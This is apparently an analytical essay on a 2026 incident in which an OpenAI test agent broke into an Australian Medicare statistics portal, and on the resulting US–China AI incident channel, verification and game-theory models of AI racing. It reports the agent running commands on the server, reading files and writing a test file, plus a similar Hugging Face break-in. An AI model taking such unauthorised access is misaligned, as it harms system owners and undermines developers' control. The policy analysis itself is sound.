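In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government for nearly twelve weeks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, the day Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

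### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

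OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken passwords or arranged a way back in. The non-public data it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported that the breach might also have affected the institute and two state agencies, though nobody had confirmed this.

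The harm was small, but the news travelled slowly.

| Event | Australian date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
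| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed a public mailbox for tips about security flaws, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. Documents the Australian government released in November show that government staff later worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

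Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern", and publicly complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

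In his reported remarks, Albanese blamed OpenAI, not the American government. He had some reason to be harsher, since his government was already in a dispute with Washington and American technology companies over the Australian ban on social media for children under 16. But Australia and the United States are allies that share intelligence, and he had no reason to suspect Washington of breaking in to read health statistics.

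### If the site had been Chinese

Suppose OpenAI had asked the agent about health spending in China, and the agent had broken into a government website there. If Chinese defenders had missed the intrusion, as the Australians did, OpenAI would still have found it in August. It would then have had to decide whether to email a Chinese ministry itself or ask the US government to pass on the news.

The incident could have gone worse if the defenders had noticed the intrusion. They would have seen an intruder read settings, list files and check whether the server accepted new files, much as a spy would when preparing for a longer stay. If they had traced the commands to an American company, Beijing might have complained to Washington in July. American officials would have denied involvement in good faith, because even OpenAI did not yet know. OpenAI's admission in September would then have made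 the denial look like a lie.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, raised this possibility with Channel 4 News in the week of the summit, asking what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website next, or the reverse. Qian argued that each government needed a way to convince the other that its agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the situation "really terrifying". In her view, less trust makes it more dangerous, because neither country would know whether a model had gone wrong or somebody had acted deliberately.

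The argument is strong because an accident and an attack could leave the same traces on the server. If they do, investigators will be as suspicious after examining them as they were before. Albanese had almost no suspicion of Washington to begin with, but Chinese officials would have a good deal. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that, by Trump's account, Xi raised American cyberattacks on China with him in May.

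A message from Washington blaming a rogue agent would not settle whether an intrusion was deliberate, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. The message would be much more convincing if it came before Beijing had noticed the intrusion than if it came only after a Chinese complaint, because a spy would normally have kept quiet. An incident channel therefore works best when developers quickly notice what their agents have done, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to do so.

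A break-in at a health statistics site would probably not have ruined the September summit, which both presidents wanted. Beijing would more likely have protested and used the case to criticise American AI companies. An agent inside a Chinese power grid's control system would be much more dangerous, even if it got there by the same kind of accident.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had begun discussing AI risks before any of these incidents. Joe Biden and Xi launched a dialogue in November 2023, and experts from both countries met in Geneva in 2024 without significant results. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

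The Trump administration took up the idea in the spring of 2026. Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* reported in early May that officials were considering regular talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. China then announced that the two countries had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the same, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. CSIS noted soon after the summit that Washington had issued no similar statement.

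The proposal for an incident channel became public in September. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the meeting). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was mostly about trade, with one sentence on the AI discussions. Before the summit, Bessent said that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

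The presidents finished their talks in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Instead, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh of the eight items.

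| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Human control of AI, September | Not in the sentences on AI | In Xi's remarks, but not on the list of results |
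| Human control of AI, November | Bessent claimed an agreement on military decisions | Xi called for human control in general |

The two September lists agree on nearly everything of substance. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the term's use in the American list probably does not limit the channel to systems smarter than people. The presidents' accompanying remarks differed much more. Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). Trump said he was not looking to open American AI to China, because the United States was leading by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety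 channel*).

By November the channel was apparently still unfinished. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report on the speech, adds that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

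Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had not released its own account by the next day. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement, and the Chinese wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention the military. Bessent may have been describing a real conversation, but nobody could hold Beijing to it.

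Each government has published only one sentence about the channel, in September. By the start of December, neither appears to have released any rules for using it or an account of a session of the new dialogue. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expect to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

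### What a working channel would need

Arab 48 reported that the American fact sheet does not specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents would require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would have to give.

Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within a day of finding the Medicare breach, and the US government had been required to warn the Australian government within another day, the Australian government would have known four weeks earlier, but still eight weeks after the break-in.

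Triolo also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutes. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it, and senior officials heard about it four days later. Permanent staff who could check a technical claim and knew which minister to call would probably have saved most of that time.

The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thought a likely trigger for a report was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

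Triolo's threshold would produce more messages, many of them about trivial intrusions, and each would embarrass the sender. Chan's would be easier to agree on, but the first message might arrive when the hospital was already offline and the other government was looking for someone to blame. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for preventing a mistaken accusation, provided that most reports stay with technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would quickly send both leaders the most serious cases, such as one affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons.

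*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more detailed procedure. Officials would work through eight criteria and then either escalate an incident to international coordination, send an alert or discard it. They would first ask whether AI was a cause and whether existing law excludes the incident. They would immediately escalate any case of AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of control by the developer, even if nobody had yet been hurt. For everything else, they would consider how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether it was reversible. They would send an alert about a near miss that revealed a danger to others.

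Under these criteria, the right response to the Medicare breach depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If the phrase covers any agent that does something its developer did not intend, the breach would require escalation. If it covers only agents the developer can no longer stop, the breach was at most a near miss, because OpenAI still ran the model and the damage was slight. The United States and China would need to agree on a definition before an incident, since each would prefer the narrow one for its own companies and the broad one for the other's.

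Gomez and colleagues tried their procedure on ten incidents, escalating five, sending alerts for two and discarding three. They had designed the procedure and chosen the cases, so the results are weak evidence of how officials would perform in a crisis, but the exercise exposed gaps in existing law. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also makes reporting depend on harm in nearly every case. Under these provisions, a developer could therefore have no duty to report the theft of weights that would make an outbreak possible until harm occurred.

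They also recommend judging incidents with the same root cause together. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face within four weeks of each other, both times during a test. An official who saw only the Australian case might reasonably have discarded it, but one who saw both would have recognised a pattern at one company.

The procedure has its own gap, because it keeps the military exemptions in existing rules. It excluded a case of military AI targeting for this reason. If the US–China channel had the same exemption, neither side would have to report an escaped military agent, even though the other would be especially likely to mistake it for an attack. The two militaries could cover such cases in the memorandum on crisis communication that they agreed in September to finish, but no published text indicates that they will.

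### Proof without secrets

Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The most convincing evidence of an accident would be the agent's full record, including its reasoning, which is what persuaded outside reviewers after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would not want to give that record to the Chinese government, because it could reveal how the company tests its models and how they find flaws. Trump's refusal to open American AI up to China also suggests that the record would not be shared. A Chinese ministry would be just as reluctant to explain how an intruder had got into its network.

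A first report could leave out most of this. If the times and commands it listed matched the victim's own logs, the sender must have had the agent's records. A match would not show that the agent had acted on its own, so the two governments might also need a technical reviewer whom both trusted to read the rest. Such a reviewer would be hard to find, and the September texts don't provide for one.

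The channel would also have to keep working during an outbreak that disrupted ordinary telecommunications, as one group in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise pointed out. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project, CATALINK, to build a more resilient global communications system for preventing conflict, but neither government has said what equipment the AI channel will use.

These arrangements rely on the developer's records, so they would help much less if the agent ran on an open-weight model like Kimi K3. The channel could still carry a warning from whoever found the agent first.

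### Would Beijing answer?

China has repeatedly declined to use existing crisis lines. Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's negotiations on the AI dialogue, told Mint that Chinese officials did not answer after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, or when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023. He saw some value in a hotline but said the fundamental question was whether China would use it. In August 2022 Beijing suspended the military hotline because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

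An AI incident might be easier to discuss than the 2023 balloon. China would have had to answer for its own balloon, whereas after an accident like the Medicare breach the United States would have to explain and China would only have to listen. But in 2001 China regarded itself as the injured party and still did not answer the phone. A written notice to a technical desk might be more reliable than a call, since no senior official would have to decide on the spot whether to answer.

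The channel is more likely to work if the escaped model is American than if it is Chinese. Each government would be reluctant to report an escape by one of its own country's models, but American companies admitted several accidents in 2026, and Beijing has no comparable record of disclosure.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives another reason for doubt in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. People who had taken part in official US–China talks thought progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Experts from unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about almost every topic. The first group had more experience of failed negotiations, but mostly on subjects other than AI.

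Kimmel also recalled a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. It did not last, partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent. An AI channel would fail for the same reason if the governments had to establish in every message that an incident was an accident.

Relations in late 2026 were better than this history suggests. Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers held safety talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and these meetings may help. However, the two governments usually talk when relations are good, and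 China has tended to break off talks when relations deteriorate.

### Did the incidents bring about the agreement?

The incidents did not cause the dialogue, because Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, a month before the Medicare breach and two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Albanese's announcement of the Medicare breach did not prompt the American proposal for an incident channel either, because American officials had made the proposal three days earlier, on 20 September. They could have known about the breach privately, but there is no evidence that they did.

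The earlier incidents probably made an existing plan for the channel more specific and more urgent. In May, some private analysts thought an AI hotline could eventually follow from the talks. Four months later, after a summer in which American AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems, Bessent made it a priority and named uncontrolled agents as one reason. But he also cited cyberattacks by non-state groups, and both governments wanted results to announce at a summit.

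This modestly supports the prediction about shared exposure. The accidents involved American models, and the two governments responded by agreeing to warn each other. In the same months, Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 and, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Evidently, neither government thought cooperating on accidents required it to compete less.

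The agreement places no limit on how either country develops AI, and neither government has a means of checking what the other does. War on the Rocks describes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, rather than arms control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

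One more ambitious proposal, Plan A, includes a pause in AI training by 2029, but Kimmel warns that China might see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain it. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If Congress imposed one, it would bind only the United States, with no promise from Beijing to match it.

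Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release comes closest to addressing limits. Better tests might show that a model was too dangerous to release, but neither government has promised the other that it would withhold such a model.

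## A worked model of blame, shared exposure and joint limits

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to an incident channel but not to any limit on AI development. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how a government could want such limits and still refuse to adopt them first.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

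In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. In an assurance game, each player would rather cooperate than take advantage of the other, but only if the other cooperates too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the assurance game with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who suspects that another will leave has a reason to leave first.

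States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Leaders who do not understand the dilemma assume that their own preparations would alarm only an aggressor, so they take a rival's objections as proof of hostile plans.

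Sometimes they overlook restraint altogether. In 1903 a British officer assessed whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He favoured building after considering what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. He never considered what would happen if neither did, which, as Jervis points out, strongly biased the analysis.

Researchers disagree about which game describes competition over AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that governments value being ahead more than being safe, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, treats a race to superintelligence as an assurance game. In their example, Washington thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a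 20% chance China will build it if Washington holds back, with equally bad results. Holding back is therefore riskier, but it would become safer if Washington put the chance of China building it below 10%.

### A model with two states

Both descriptions can be right, depending on how dangerous a government thinks its own AI development is. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration and cannot predict what either government will do. Two states each choose once whether to race or restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. If only one state races, it gains *g* and the other loses *l*. Each state expects harm *a* from its own racing and harm *b* from its rival's.

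| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −*l* − *b* |
| **State races** | *g* − *a* | −*a* − *b* |

Let *g* be 4 and *l* be 6. If the rival restrains itself, racing yields *g* − *a* and restraint yields 0, so racing is better when *a* is below 4. If the rival races, racing yields −*a* − *b* and restraint yields −*l* − *b*, so racing is better when *a* is below 6. In the three cases below, *b* is 1.

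| *a* | Both restrain | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −7 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Restrain if the rival does, otherwise race |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | −7 | −8 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

At *a* = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each races and gets −2, although both could have had 0. At *a* = 5 they are in an assurance game, and a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (*l* − *a*)/(*l* − *g*), which is 50% here. If the loss from being left behind were 10 instead of 6, this threshold would be 83%.

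Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He cites the American debate over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about *l*. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

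### What blame changes

Blaming the rival's model makes a state want a deal more but doesn't change its incentive to race without one. The rival's harm, *b*, appears in both payoffs in the right-hand column of the first table, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Suppose an outbreak convinces Washington that Chinese models are much more dangerous than it had thought, and its *b* rises from 1 to 8 while its *a* stays at 1. If both countries race, Washington now expects −9 instead of −2, so an agreement that stopped both would be worth 9 instead of 2. But racing is still better by the same amounts as before, 3 if China restrains itself and 5 if China races.

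The same is true of much of what people call shared exposure. A state slows its own development when it fears causing an accident itself. If it fears only its rival's accidents, it is still exposed, but that exposure gives it no reason to slow down.

Blame can still do damage in the assurance game by reducing trust. If officials decide that the other government is reckless or dishonest, they may think it less likely to keep to a limit. At *a* = 5, lowering their estimate of that probability from 60% to 40% would move them from restraint to racing.

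Published models are more detailed and reach a similar result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds that countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The report's model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the risks, which an argument over a rogue AI's origin would make much less likely.

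*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, whoever caused it, which is an extreme case of shared exposure. In one of its settings, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched countries, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

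If one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both go at the same pace, the same formulas give a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of winning, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it mostly wants to avoid disaster. The follower's best chance is to speed up while the leader is being careful. American officials who fear that China would exploit a pause have this case in mind.

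### The three origins, seen from both capitals

A rogue model's origin affects the choice mainly by changing whose development each government fears.

| Origin | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | *a* rises, because an American company lost control | *b* rises; *a* rises only if officials expect Chinese models to do the same |
| American open-weight model | *a* rises if officials blame the release as well as the operator | *b* rises; *a* rises if officials think of China's own open models |
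| Chinese open-weight model | *b* rises; *a* rises only if officials expect American models to do the same | *a* rises, unless officials put all the blame on the operator |

Suppose both governments start with *a* at 3, so both race. An accident with a closed American model raises Washington's *a* to 5 but leaves Beijing's at 3. Washington would now restrain itself if Beijing did, but Beijing would race regardless, and Washington, expecting this, would race too. If Washington's *a* rose to 7, it would restrain itself even if Beijing raced. Joint restraint requires *a* to be above 4 for both governments, so the accident must also frighten the government whose country did not build the model enough to raise its *a* above 4.

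Beijing has some reason to draw that lesson from an American accident, because Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Washington has even more reason to draw it from a Chinese accident, because American models are better at breaking into computers. But American officials would find it politically much easier to treat a rogue Kimi or Qwen as proof of Chinese carelessness. In that case *b* would rise but *a* would not, and the race would continue.

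With open weights, governments can also stop developers from publishing weights while letting them train closed models as fast as before. Publishing probably brings a country less advantage than having the best model, so less fear of harm would lead a government to stop it. If being the only country to publish gained 2 and being the only one not to publish lost 3, a government would stop publication for good once it expected more than 3 in harm from its own releases, but it would allow training until the expected harm from training was much higher. China's draft licences for exporting weights would make such a limit on publishing possible. After an outbreak involving an open-weight model, both governments would therefore be likely to restrict releases well before they restricted training.

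### Released weights and the value of defence

Weights that are already public add a harm, *w*, that neither government can remove by restraining itself now. It lowers all four payoffs equally, so by itself it doesn't change either government's choice. But it makes a deal less satisfying, because the old copies remain even after both sides have kept their promises.

Better AI might help a state defend itself against those copies, and players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted faster development of AI defences for this reason. If racing would prevent *d* of the harm, the two thresholds rise from 4 and 6 to 4 + *d* and 6 + *d*. When *d* is 2, a state at *a* = 5, which would have matched its rival's restraint, now races whatever the rival does. A state at *a* = 7, which would have restrained itself regardless, now does so only if its rival does. An outbreak that made both governments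 more afraid of their own models could still speed up the race if it increased the value of defence by more than it increased that fear.

A government can reduce *d* by finding other ways to defend itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI development takes. Their strategy includes making AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces, but it does not try to win the race or slow it down. If the strategy worked, being left behind would also be less harmful, which would lower *l* and make restraint less risky.

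The decision can also depend on *b* if racing helps a state defend itself against its rival. The simple model assumes that a state's own racing does nothing to reduce the harm from its rival's. Many supporters of racing believe it does, and that America must build the most powerful AI first because somebody less careful would otherwise do so. Suppose racing averts a quarter of the harm from a racing rival. At *b* = 8 it averts 2, so the threshold for racing against that rival rises from 6 to 8, and a state at *a* = 7 would race if it expected its rival to. Blame would then directly encourage racing, but only if racing really made the rival's system less likely or less harmful. Racing would do neither for a model whose weights were already public.

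### What the model leaves out

Several companies and states are racing, and one that refuses to stop can ruin a deal for the rest. At *a* = 5, a state needs at least a 50% chance that nobody else races to justify restraint. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of restraining itself, the chance that all four do is only 41%, which is below that threshold. A government can largely solve this problem at home by making limits compulsory, so American companies that fear slowing down alone might welcome a law. Developers outside the United States and China matter less at first because they are further behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, whereas the next competitor would probably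 take a couple of years to catch up with both countries.

Governments also do not act only on national costs and benefits. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party trying to keep the presidency may prefer short-term gains to what is best for the country in the long run. Public opinion could push the other way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. These figures do not show how many would accept a slowdown that let China take the lead.

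The model assumes that two racing countries are always worse off than two restrained ones, but faster progress might leave both better off if it brought them new medicines and economic growth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always play safely can expect 59 points each over the whole game. Two who always take the unsafe option can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is better for both only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. A government that thinks the danger is small would therefore not want joint limits even if it trusted its rival completely.

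Sabotage is a third option besides racing and restraint, and blame makes it more attractive. A racing state that stopped its rival's project would gain *g* + *b*, which is 5 when *b* is 1 and 12 when *b* is 8. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise were willing to take such risks against a Chinese system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that real governments would go as far as attacking data centres, because both countries have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not work, and many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

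Finally, *a* and *b* are beliefs, and each government influences what its own people and officials believe. Propaganda tends to describe the rival's models as dangerous and the country's own as safe, which raises *b* and lowers *a*. Countries with those beliefs keep racing, even though that is when a deal would be most valuable. In negotiations, a government also has reason to exaggerate its fears so that its rival thinks it is ready to cooperate. Chinese commentators who dismiss American safety warnings as marketing are making an argument about *a*, and only evidence they can check themselves is likely to change their minds.

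### Checking that the other side has stopped

In the middle case, where each side would stop if the other did, governments need to be able to distinguish cooperation from defection (Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*). Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheating rival early enough for the other state to start racing and catch up. Misplaced trust is then less dangerous, so at *a* = 5 the confidence a state needs before it restrains itself falls from 50% to about 17%.

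Inspection can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. At *a* = 1, a state that cheats on a deal gains 3 if it isn't caught, but ends up in a race with its rival if it is. With *b* at 1, a 60% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. With *b* at 8, 25% is enough, because each side has much more to lose if the deal collapses. Blaming the rival's models can therefore strengthen an agreement once there is a way to check compliance.

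Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The time new chips take to respond to servers around the world could also reveal their rough location, though the owner might be able to fake the responses unless the chips were better protected against tampering.

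Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could re-run parts of that work in another data centre that both countries trusted. The first data centre would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group, so they could answer users' requests but not join efficiently in a large training run. Interviews and whistleblower protection could uncover projects that inspectors missed.

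Inspections could begin immediately if both governments allowed them, but Scher and Thiergart think most of the other methods need years of research first. The biggest technical difficulty is that a country could spread a secret training run over many smaller data centres, so even a group of 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

### Going first where the other side can see it

A state can also build confidence by restraining itself visibly. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and through cooperation, partly because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing is more likely to match American restraint than many in Washington assume.

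*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a narrower promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. In the model, this would lower Beijing's *l*. At *a* = 5, lowering *l* from 6 to 5.5 would reduce the confidence Beijing needed from 50% to 33%. The paper notes that the United States accepted a similar trade during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

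Such promises are hard to believe because a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful might consider the penalty for breaking one trivial. A later president might also want different things, and Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. Patell and Guest therefore think promises would work better while Beijing was still unsure whether America could gain such an advantage.

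Pauses by companies might also serve as signals, since Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and Beijing had no independent way to check them. A pause that Chinese inspectors could confirm would be far more convincing, but far harder for an American company to accept.

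### What a treaty might contain

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement to carry out such a ban. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join.

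The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that made training more efficient, since developers could otherwise build stronger models without breaking the computing limit.

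These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow, and gpt-oss-120b about five times as much. China's proposed threshold for export licences is a hundred times higher than the ban's limit. The drafters accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. In the model, the treaty suits governments whose *a* is already well above 4.

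Jervis suggests a more gradual route, in which two states that do not trust each other divide a large bargain into small ones, so that each loses little if the other cheats and can stop before the next step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also describe a phased version of their agreement. Washington and Beijing could begin by exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, then let each other inspect a few data centres, and only later accept a limit on training.

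### Why released weights are harder to police

A joint limit on new releases would be fairly simple to check, apart from leaks and theft, because each government can easily see whether its rival's companies are still publishing weights. Copies of older models are much harder to control, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The draft treaty's chip limit shows the difference. Sixteen H100 chips together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3 even in compressed form. But a compressed copy of the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B would fit on one. Inspections costing millions of dollars could confirm that neither country was training a new model even while rogue agents ran on hardware too small to monitor.

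To stop copies from spreading, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre. That would work for closed models if the security was good enough, but it is too late for Qwen, Llama or Kimi K3. For those, the two governments could help each other contain an outbreak, but neither could prove to the other that the last copy was gone.
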